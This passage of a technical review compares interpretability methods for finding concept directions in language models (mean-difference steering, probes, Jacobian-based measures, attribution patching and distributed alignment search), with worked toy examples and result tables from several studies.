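| Direction | Unit vector | Gap between means | Within-class standard deviation | AUROC | Effect, case 1 | Effect, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
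| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.24 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regularised, λ = τ = 3 | (0.89, −0.45) | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.45, −0.89) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| First principal component | (0.94, 0.33) | 1.89 | 2.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The Fisher discriminant is the best detector in both cases, because detection depends only on the states. Intervening along it has the largest effect in case 2 but the smallest in case 1, where its effect is less than half that of the mean difference. No method can distinguish the two cases using only the recorded states and labels.

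There is still a reason to expect something closer to case 1 in a real network. Steering along the mean difference moves a state the way the property moves it in real text, and those are the changes that the later layers have learned to handle. The two directions are related by a formula. If $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the states and $\pi$ the share with the property, then

$$\Sigma_h\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

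In the example, $\Sigma_h$ has rows $(6, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, and multiplying it by $(2, -4)$ gives $(4, 0)$, which points along the mean difference. The discriminant is a filter that picks out a signal, and the mean difference is the pattern that the signal leaves in the states. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They treat the encoder's weights as detectors, which may contain more than the signal of interest, and the decoder's vectors as the features themselves.

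### Measuring both uses along the family

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three instruction-tuned models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They computed $w_\lambda$ for 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$. They then used each of these directions, as well as the mean difference itself, both as a probe and for steering, at a layer about 44% of the way through the model.

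They studied truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the log odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". They estimated the directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half.

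For each model and property, all directions had the same side effect, measured as the KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences. It was set to the side effect of the mean difference at a tenth of the residual norm in LLaMA and Qwen and a hundredth in Gemma, and ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028.

In all six combinations of model and property, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths with a coarser set of six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, and in 55 of those the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had no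 useful effect. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the chosen layer, but weaker evidence that it would appear in a fourth model, because neighbouring layers of one model are far from independent.

The loss from steering with the probe depends on the property and the texts. In the main runs, the probe and the steering used different texts. For example, the sentiment probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt used the first 24 words and the closing phrase. A control experiment used matched texts for both. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect at the same side effect. The "best intermediate" direction is the one that steered best on one half of the test data, and its effect was measured on the other half.

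| Property and model | λ = τ, main texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate, main texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
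| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect in the main runs, and no intermediate direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction gained 27% to 56% over the mean difference, but with matched texts the gain shrank in Qwen and vanished in LLaMA and Gemma. This control also shortened the texts used to estimate the sentiment directions, so it is unclear which of the two changes reduced the gain. The ratio of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is misleading because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which left a much weaker baseline for the intermediate direction.

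A simple calculation explains much of this. If only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the behaviour, a direction's relative effect is its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by the relative size of the push the budget allows. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the push was 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the probe should steer weakly. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher in every case. However, the predictions were too low for Gemma (0.33 predicted against 0.64 measured for truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$) and for some of the sentiment gains, so other components of the push must also affect the behaviour there.

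Gemma also provides the clearest example of a direction that steers a model but detects a concept poorly, since its mean difference for truthfulness steered the model despite an AUROC of only 0.60. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. They can steer a model even when converting them directly into token scores doesn't reveal the task.

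High probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. The mean difference raised the answer margin by 0.333 at layer 14 but by only 0.011 at layer 28, even though larger side effects were allowed there. Probe accuracy does not predict this drop, which is why *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) instead examines how directly the output layer can decode the concept.

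The experiment is limited because Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested the truthfulness directions on questions from the same dataset, and they measured answer margins, which can shift without changing the model's answer. They also computed their probes from the formula for $w_\lambda$, so a trained logistic probe might behave somewhat differently. Within these limits, the experiment firmly supports the result that different parts of the family work best for detection and steering, but it doesn't firmly establish that an intermediate direction beats the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore the sensible first candidate for steering, and a few values of $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $100\tau$ are easy to test as alternatives.

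### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods on many more concepts, but only in one model family, Gemma 2. It covers 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, at two layers each, with 144 training examples per concept. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the intervention pushes it towards the concept. A language model judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each method and concept, *AxBench* tries 14 intervention strengths on half of the instructions, then scores the best one on the other half.

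| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

In *AxBench*, the mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. The probe steers no better than the first principal component, which detects concepts far less well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised their AUROC by 0.22 but slightly lowered their steering score. The benchmark doesn't hold the side effect constant, but its points for fluency and instruction-following penalise interventions that damage the answer. Stronger interventions alone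 are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of the mean difference.

All the directions found from recorded states score low in absolute terms. Asking the model to include the concept worked almost four times as well as the mean difference, so the direction that scores best in this comparison may still be a weak way to control the model.

The low scores for autoencoders may partly reflect poor labels, as *AxBench* acknowledges. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and filtered the features by a proxy for their influence on the output. The selected features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. However, the method kept only the best-matching pairs of features and tags, which is easier than finding a feature for every concept on a fixed list.

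### Removing what a probe finds

A subspace can also predict a property that matters for the task and still be unnecessary at the site where the experimenter finds it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open, the "top of the stack". Depth (the number of open brackets) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs) also describe the nesting.

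Probes on the states after the final layer partly recovered depth and distance, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 respectively. Sharma and colleagues then removed the subspaces the probes had found and measured accuracy on brackets whose partner was at least ten positions away. Removing the depth direction had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional distance subspace also had no effect, whereas removing a random subspace of the same rank lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. At rank 8, removing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 48.5 points for a random subspace.

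Blocking a single attention link, from the closing position to the top of the stack in the second layer, reduced accuracy much more, by 96.7 points. Blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. Results were comparable in a similar model trained on subject–verb agreement in template sentences, where blocking the link from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

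The comparison is less even than it looks from these numbers, because blocking the link withholds everything the closing position would have received from the opening bracket. A probe could identify the top bracket from the residual stream with perfect accuracy, but removing the direction it used also did far less damage than blocking the link.

The effect of removing directions also depends on where in the model they are removed. Sharma and colleagues removed the distance directions from the queries and keys too, the vectors whose dot products determine where a head attends. At ranks 8 to 32, this lowered the share of attention on the top of the stack by 0.78 to 0.89, so the directions do help the model find the right bracket. If the residual-stream removals were made after the final layer, where the probes were fitted, they came too late to affect that step. The same subspace would then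 need testing at an earlier site before anyone could call it inactive.

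## Finding subspaces from gradients and trained interventions

Recorded states and labels could not distinguish the two cases in the earlier two-entry example, because the cases differed only in what the later layers compute. Gradient methods and trained interventions both take that computation into account. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the state. Trained interventions adjust a subspace until patching it gives the output that a hypothesis predicts.

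### The averaged Jacobian

Let $y$ be the model's logits and $h$ the state at the site. The Jacobian $J(x) = \partial y/\partial h$ is a matrix with one row per logit and one column per entry of the state. If an experimenter changes the state by a small vector $\delta$, the logits change by about $J\delta$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J], \qquad v^\top G\, v = \mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2.$$

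For small steps along a unit direction $v$, the mean squared change in the logits per unit step is $v^\top G v$. The leading eigenvector of $G$, which can be computed without labels, is the direction to which the logits are most sensitive, and each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest sensitivity perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Sensitive logits don't always mean sensitive predictions. A direction that raises every logit by the same amount can have a large $v^\top G v$, yet it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The Fisher matrix behind the KL budget avoids this problem by weighting the logits with the model's probabilities $p$:

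$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J\big].$$

If the experimenter cares about a single measure, such as the log odds of Yes over No, the Jacobian shrinks to one row, the gradient $g^\top$. Then

$$v^\top G\, v = \mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top g)^2\big] = \big(v^\top\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v^\top g).$$

The first term is, to first order, the square of the average effect of steering by one unit. The second is the spread of that effect across inputs, so a direction can score highly under $G$ even if its effect is unreliable. Suppose the gradient is $(2, 1)$ on half of the inputs and $(-2, 1)$ on the other half. Then $G$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its leading eigenvector is the first axis. But steering along that axis has an average effect of zero, while steering by one unit along the second axis adds 1 on every input. The mean gradient $\mathbb{E}[g]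 = (0, 1)$ points along the second axis. It is the better starting point for steering with a reliable average effect, while $G$ is more useful for patching, where the sign of the shift already varies with the input.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

The eigenvalues of $G$ show how widely the sensitivity is spread. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $\bar\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and two formulas turn these shares into a number of directions:

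$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar\lambda_i^2}.$$

For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum in the exponent is $0.5\ln 2 + 0.5\ln 4 = 1.04$, so the effective rank is $e^{1.04} = 2.83$. The squared shares add up to $0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375$, so the participation ratio is $1/0.375 = 2.67$. With $k$ equal eigenvalues, both measures equal $k$.

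The two measures can disagree badly when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues. If one direction has half of the sensitivity and a thousand others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 63 and the participation ratio is 4. An experimenter can't determine from either number how many directions to patch, since one direction captures half of the sensitivity and capturing all of it takes 1,001. A plot of the cumulative shares is more informative.

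In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) define the causal dimensionality of a layer as the effective rank of $G$. Computing $G$ exactly for all the logits would take about 2,300 passes per input in Gemma-2-2B, one for each entry of the state, so they estimate the causal dimensionality indirectly from autoencoder features. Their estimate for one Gemma layer has a very wide interval. A method that needs less computation is to draw a vector $z$ of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1 and compute $J^\top z$ in one backward pass. The expected value of $(J^\top z)(J^\top z)^\top$ is $J^\top J$, so averaging over many inputs and draws estimates $G$.

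A participation ratio means little unless the reader knows which matrix it summarises. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) report values of 2,198 and 1,291 for states with 2,304 entries, also in Gemma-2-2B. They computed both from squared correlations between the states of two layers, using layers one apart for the first value and ten apart for the second. These values describe how much of the state a linear map can carry forward, but don't measure any effect on the output.

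### Attribution patching

Patching many sites or directions one at a time requires a new run for each. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. If $g$ is the gradient of the output measure at the base state, then

$$m(h_{\text{source}}) - m(h_{\text{base}}) \approx g^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

and for a subspace the estimate is $g^\top PP^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$. One forward pass on each input and one backward pass on the base input supply everything needed for every layer and position, and scoring another direction costs only a few dot products.

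In the toy model whose log odds equal the second entry, the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Its coordinate along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.8. The source and base states differ by 2 along $v$, so the estimated effect is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. This matches the measured effect exactly because the toy model is linear.

The estimate can fail when the later computation is nonlinear. Suppose the measure is $\max(0, z)$ for some coordinate $z$ of the state, with $z = -1$ on the base input and $z = 3$ on the source. Patching raises the measure from 0 to 3, but the gradient at the base is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. With the inputs swapped, the gradient is 1, the prediction is −4 and the true change is −3. Running the comparison in both directions takes little compute and can reveal this failure.

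The approximation is often good enough for ranking candidates. Sarkar and Deka compared it with exact patching on 1,000 randomly chosen autoencoder features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation was 0.84 overall and above 0.95 among the 5% of features with the highest scores. The scores predicted the effect of removing a feature poorly. Their rank correlation was 0.36 with the effect of setting the feature to zero and 0.19 with the effect of setting it to its mean, and the interval for the latter included zero.

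Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used both exact patching and attribution patching to choose which attention heads to steer. They tested three tasks (inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy and switching from prose to verse) with three steering methods each. In Qwen-14B, steering the heads chosen by attribution patching gave success rates within 0.06 of those from exact patching in all nine combinations. Heads chosen by probe accuracy did worse than heads chosen by attribution patching in six of the nine. These results concern the outputs of attention heads, not directions in the residual stream. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also note that attribution patching approximates exact patching less well at the first and last layers.

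### Sensitive directions that inputs never use

The output may respond strongly to a direction along which natural inputs barely move the state. Suppose $G$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the states have variances of 0.0001 and 4 along those axes. Multiplying sensitivity by variance gives 0.01 for the first axis and 4 for the second. The second axis therefore accounts for 400 times as much of the variation in the output across real inputs, even though the output is 100 times as sensitive to the first.

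Steering along the first axis would have a large effect, probably because it pushes the state somewhere that training never shaped. An experimenter could mistake this effect for evidence that the model uses the axis. Principal components have the opposite weakness, because they measure how far states move but ignore the response.

If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the states, the leading eigenvectors of $C^{1/2} G\, C^{1/2}$ combine the two considerations. Each eigenvector $u$ corresponds to a step $C^{1/2}u$ in the original space, whose length reflects how much the states vary. Attribution patching also accounts for natural variation, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two real states, but Sarkar and Deka's definition of causal dimensionality has no term for it.

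### Distributed alignment search, step by step

Gradients estimate the effect of a small change to the activations, but patching usually makes a large one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) runs the patched model during training, so it optimises the full effect of the patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, and *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. In the Alpaca task, the model receives a price range and an amount, and must answer Yes only if the amount lies within the range.

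1. The experimenter states a hypothesis about a variable. One hypothesis for the price task is that the model computes whether the amount is above the lower bound, computes separately whether it is below the upper bound, and answers Yes if both hold.

2. The experimenter draws pairs of base and source inputs, and works out what the hypothesis predicts if the base run received the source's value of one variable. The most useful pairs are those in which neither input already has the predicted answer:

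| | Range | Amount | Above lower bound | Below upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.00 to 8.00 | 2.00 | no | yes | No |
| Source | 1.00 to 5.00 | 7.00 | yes | no | No |
| Base with the source's lower-bound variable | | | yes | yes | Yes |

3. The experimenter picks a site and a rank $k$, and starts from a random matrix $P$ with $k$ orthonormal columns, one row per entry of the state. The original method trains a full rotation of the state instead and patches $k$ of the rotated coordinates, which amounts to the same intervention.

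4. For each pair, the experimenter patches the subspace spanned by the columns of $P$ and runs the rest of the model from the patched state $h'$.

5. The loss is the average negative log probability of the predicted answer $y^*$:

$$L(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\ln p(y^* \mid h')\big].$$

Gradient descent changes $P$ and keeps its columns orthonormal. The model's own weights stay frozen.

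6. The experimenter patches new pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" strategy, because the experimenter fixes the algorithm first and then looks for where the network implements it. If no subspace scores well, the hypothesis or the site may be wrong, or the variable may not be encoded linearly. The part of the state outside the aligned subspaces keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method assumes a leftover subspace has no effect on behaviour, which the experimenter can test by patching that subspace.

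In Alpaca, which answered 85% of the price questions correctly, IIA reached 0.90 for the lower-bound variable alone and 0.86 for both bounds together. Two alternative hypotheses, based on the midpoint of the range and on the range as a single unit, reached 0.70 and 0.72. With random rotations, IIA was about 0.50 for the first two hypotheses and 0.60 for the alternatives, so comparing raw scores would have slightly favoured the alternatives. All IIA figures are the best over many sites and three random starts.

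The new pairs in the last step should differ from the training pairs in more than their numbers. Wu and colleagues trained a subspace on one fixed range, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested it on another, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the new one. Subspaces trained on the original prompts still reached 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text or changed the answers to True and False.

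Such tests are needed because gradient descent can find something in almost any large network. On a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which could not do the task, DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from constant guessing. That score fell to 0% on every robustness check. Geiger and colleagues saw a similar effect in small random networks, where IIA rose as they made the hidden layer much wider than the input.

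Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, looking for a variable that represents whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". With 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9, the IIA was 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that part of the subspace carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation.

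Other trained interventions don't use a source input. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), for example, learns the subspace together with a linear function that computes the new coordinates from the old ones, and trains both to produce a desired response. It can create behaviour that no hypothesis about the model predicts, so its success is weaker evidence about what the model computes. When used to steer the Qwen-14B heads that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose by exact patching, ReFT had a lower average success rate than the mean difference on all three tasks, though the averages cover many strengths and numbers of heads, including poor settings.

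### Choosing the rank

At the full rank $d$, subspace patching becomes whole-state patching. If the predicted answer is always the source's own answer, as it is for a single yes/no property, whole-state patching satisfies the training objective, so the objective never penalises a high rank. Pairs like the one in the price example do penalise it, because patching a subspace that carries both bounds would also change the upper-bound variable and give No instead of Yes.

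Researchers usually train DAS at several ranks, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with a few random starts each, and compare the results on held-out pairs. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the best, then measure its effect on a third set of inputs, because the held-out pairs were already used to choose the rank. Training scores are a poor guide because they tend to rise with rank. In Geiger and colleagues' network with 16 hidden units per layer, the training score on the equality task was 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight.

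Larger subspaces can also overfit more easily to chance patterns in the data. A subspace of rank $k$ in $d$ dimensions has $k(d-k)$ free parameters. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is 4,095 parameters at rank 1 and about 130,000 at rank 32, while many experiments have only a few hundred or a few thousand distinct inputs.

Boundless DAS, from Wu and colleagues, learns the rank during training. It rotates the whole state and places a movable boundary between the rotated coordinates it patches and the rest. The boundary starts soft, so coordinates near it mix base and source values, and it sharpens during training. In Alpaca, successful runs ended with 5% to 10% of the space per variable, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. This shows that a few hundred dimensions are enough, but showing that fewer are not would require a separate run at rank 1 or 10. The rotation has 16.8 million entries, so learning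 the rank means fitting many more parameters.

### Three tests of one property

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied steering, concept erasure and DAS to the same property, whether an answer to a question is correct. Probes detected it in all 11 of their models, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues argue that the three interventions establish different things, although they are often presented together as proof of a small causal subspace. Each method also fits its own direction or subspace, so strictly speaking they don't test the same subspace.

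Steering is the only one of the three that changed the language model's output. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive push lowered the error rate on 617 new questions by 9.1 points, from 0.61 to 0.52. Pushing along a random direction or one orthogonal to the learned direction changed it by less than a point. This shows that a push along the learned direction affects the answers. The scoring was crude, though, because it counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones.

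The evidence from the other five models is more mixed. The effects ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. If the two strengths are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin is about 5.5 points, which is larger than three of the six effects, so judging them would require a paired interval. In Gemma-2-2B, the learned direction moved the output 2.8 points the intended way, while the orthogonal control moved it 4.5 points the other way. Cho and colleagues subtract the control from the learned effect and report 7.3 points, but the control moved the output more than the learned direction did, which casts doubt on the result and makes the control unsuitable as a baseline to subtract.

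Concept erasure removes a property from the states by projection. RLACE, which trains the projection against a classifier, reduced the detection AUROC in five models from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. Linear detection therefore depends on what the projection removed. The test does not show whether the model needs the same information to answer questions, since no answers were generated from the erased states. It also does not show how many directions the model uses, because removing one well-chosen direction is enough in theory to defeat every linear classifier for a yes/no property, even if the model uses eight.

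A different erasure method, INLP, repeatedly fits a classifier and removes its weight direction. After 32 rounds, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75, probably because removing a probe's weight direction can leave most of the difference between the class means. In the earlier two-entry example, removing the Fisher direction would leave 89% of the length of that difference.

Cho and colleagues claim, based on DAS, that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. They trained DAS in five models at ranks from 1 to 32, and the best rank was never above 5.

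| Model | AUROC at rank 1 | Best AUROC (rank) | AUROC at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

Rank 1 comes within about 0.01 of the best score in every model. These differences are too small to justify preferring rank 3 or 5, so the simplest interpretation of the table is a single direction.

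The larger problem is that Cho and colleagues ran DAS on previously recorded states, without loading the language model. Each swap exchanged part of the state between a correct and an incorrect answer, and was meant to flip the prediction of a classifier trained on those states. The result limits how many dimensions that classifier needs, but the language model may use more, fewer or different ones. Bounding the causal rank would require running the remaining layers after each swap and measuring the model's own answers. The study gives good evidence that correctness is easy to read from very few dimensions, moderate evidence that one direction influences answers in some models, and no direct evidence about how many dimensions those models use.

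### Cost, data and typical failures

The methods differ most in how much more compute they need as the number of sites grows. Attribution patching scores every layer from the same passes. DAS needs a new training run for each combination of site, rank and random start, so 30 layers, five ranks and three starts make 450 runs. Because the model's weights are frozen, the experimenter can record the states once, but each training step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the layers after the site. It makes sense to use attribution patching to narrow down the sites, confirm the best few with exact whole-state patching, and train DAS only at those, comparing it with the mean difference from the same data.

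| Method | Passes through the model | Data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | One forward pass per text, for all layers | Labelled texts | Includes anything else that differs between the classes |
| Mean gradient of one measure | One forward and one backward pass per input | Inputs without labels | Describes small steps only, possibly along directions that real states never take |
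| Averaged Jacobian, all logits | About one pass per state entry for each input, or fewer with random vectors | Inputs without labels | Same as for the mean gradient, and also ranks effects with changing signs highly |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, for all sites | Pairs of inputs | Misses or misjudges effects where the later computation is strongly nonlinear |
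| DAS | One forward and one backward pass per pair at every training step, for each site, rank and start | Pairs with predicted answers | Fits accidents of the training pairs, or finds a direction whose effect exceeds that of the whole state |
| Boundless DAS | As for DAS, without separate runs for each rank | Pairs with predicted answers | Fits a much larger matrix and may settle on more dimensions than necessary |

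## Comparing a learned effect with patching the whole state

Patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire state that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, DAS, which trains directions by patching, typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. These scores can't measure how much of the model's computation passes through the patched part, because that amount can't be larger for a single direction than for the whole state. Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have found the right direction, so it matters whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the training.

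### Two inactive directions that work together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation. Such a direction is the sum of a "disconnected" direction, along which the state varies with the input without affecting the output, and a "dormant" direction, which can affect the output but along which the state doesn't vary with the input. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum can, because the source and base states differ along the disconnected direction, so the patch also moves the state along the dormant direction.

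Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and then adds twice the second entry to the third, so it simply returns $x$. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the patches give these results:

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
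| Second entry (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| One direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The combined direction works exactly as well as the entry that carries the signal, so an experimenter can't tell from the output alone which of the two the network uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the bag to", and must add the name that has appeared only once, Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

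They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, both at the last token. The patches swapped the position signal between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and the test sentences used new names and templates. They measured how much patching reduced the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one, as a percentage of the original log odds. At 100%, the model favours neither name on average, and above 100% it tends to give the wrong name higher odds.

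| Patch | Fall in log odds | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the log odds. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, which doesn't affect the MLP's output. This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which makes it hard to argue that the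 direction reflects something the MLP learned.

They argue that the residual stream is a safer place to search. Every earlier component that affects the last position does so by adding to the stream there, so a signal at that position can't bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP. Their residual-stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This is good evidence that the direction is close to one the model uses. But patching it still changed the output more than patching the whole residual stream did (140.7% against 123.6%), so the original puzzle also arises in the residual stream.

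### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion". When they repeated the name experiment, patching in the residual stream gave the predicted answer on about 70% of pairs and patching in the MLP did so on 4%, close to the original figures. GPT-2 solves the task more than 90% of the time, so they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything in the MLP.

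They also object to measuring effects in log odds. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal. A component that reliably removes half of the log odds matters, since three of them together would change the answer. Log odds are the better choice for a reference that describes average effects, but the example is a good reason to report their absolute change alongside any percentage.

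A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is weaker. They trained a separate direction in GPT2-XL for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and could make the model give one landmark's location for the other. As the reply points out, a direction trained and tested on a single pair can fit that pair by accident, and the experiment tests only whether the model returns the source's answer.

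The main disagreement is about geometry. Wu and colleagues argue that inputs naturally move states along some directions that don't affect the output, so even a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the removal test to the toy network's third entry, which carries the signal. The output depends only on a state's coordinate along $(0, 2, 1)$, and projecting the third entry's direction onto this line gives $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

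That result depends on not rescaling the vector to unit length. Subspace patching uses unit vectors, and patching along $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ gives the full 5 once it is rescaled. The claim in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would make the loss larger is wrong for this network. The rescaled test is no more useful here, though, because removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects the output leaves the same line, so the illusory direction passes too. The test is more informative for GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions and removing the disconnected part leaves different vectors for different directions.

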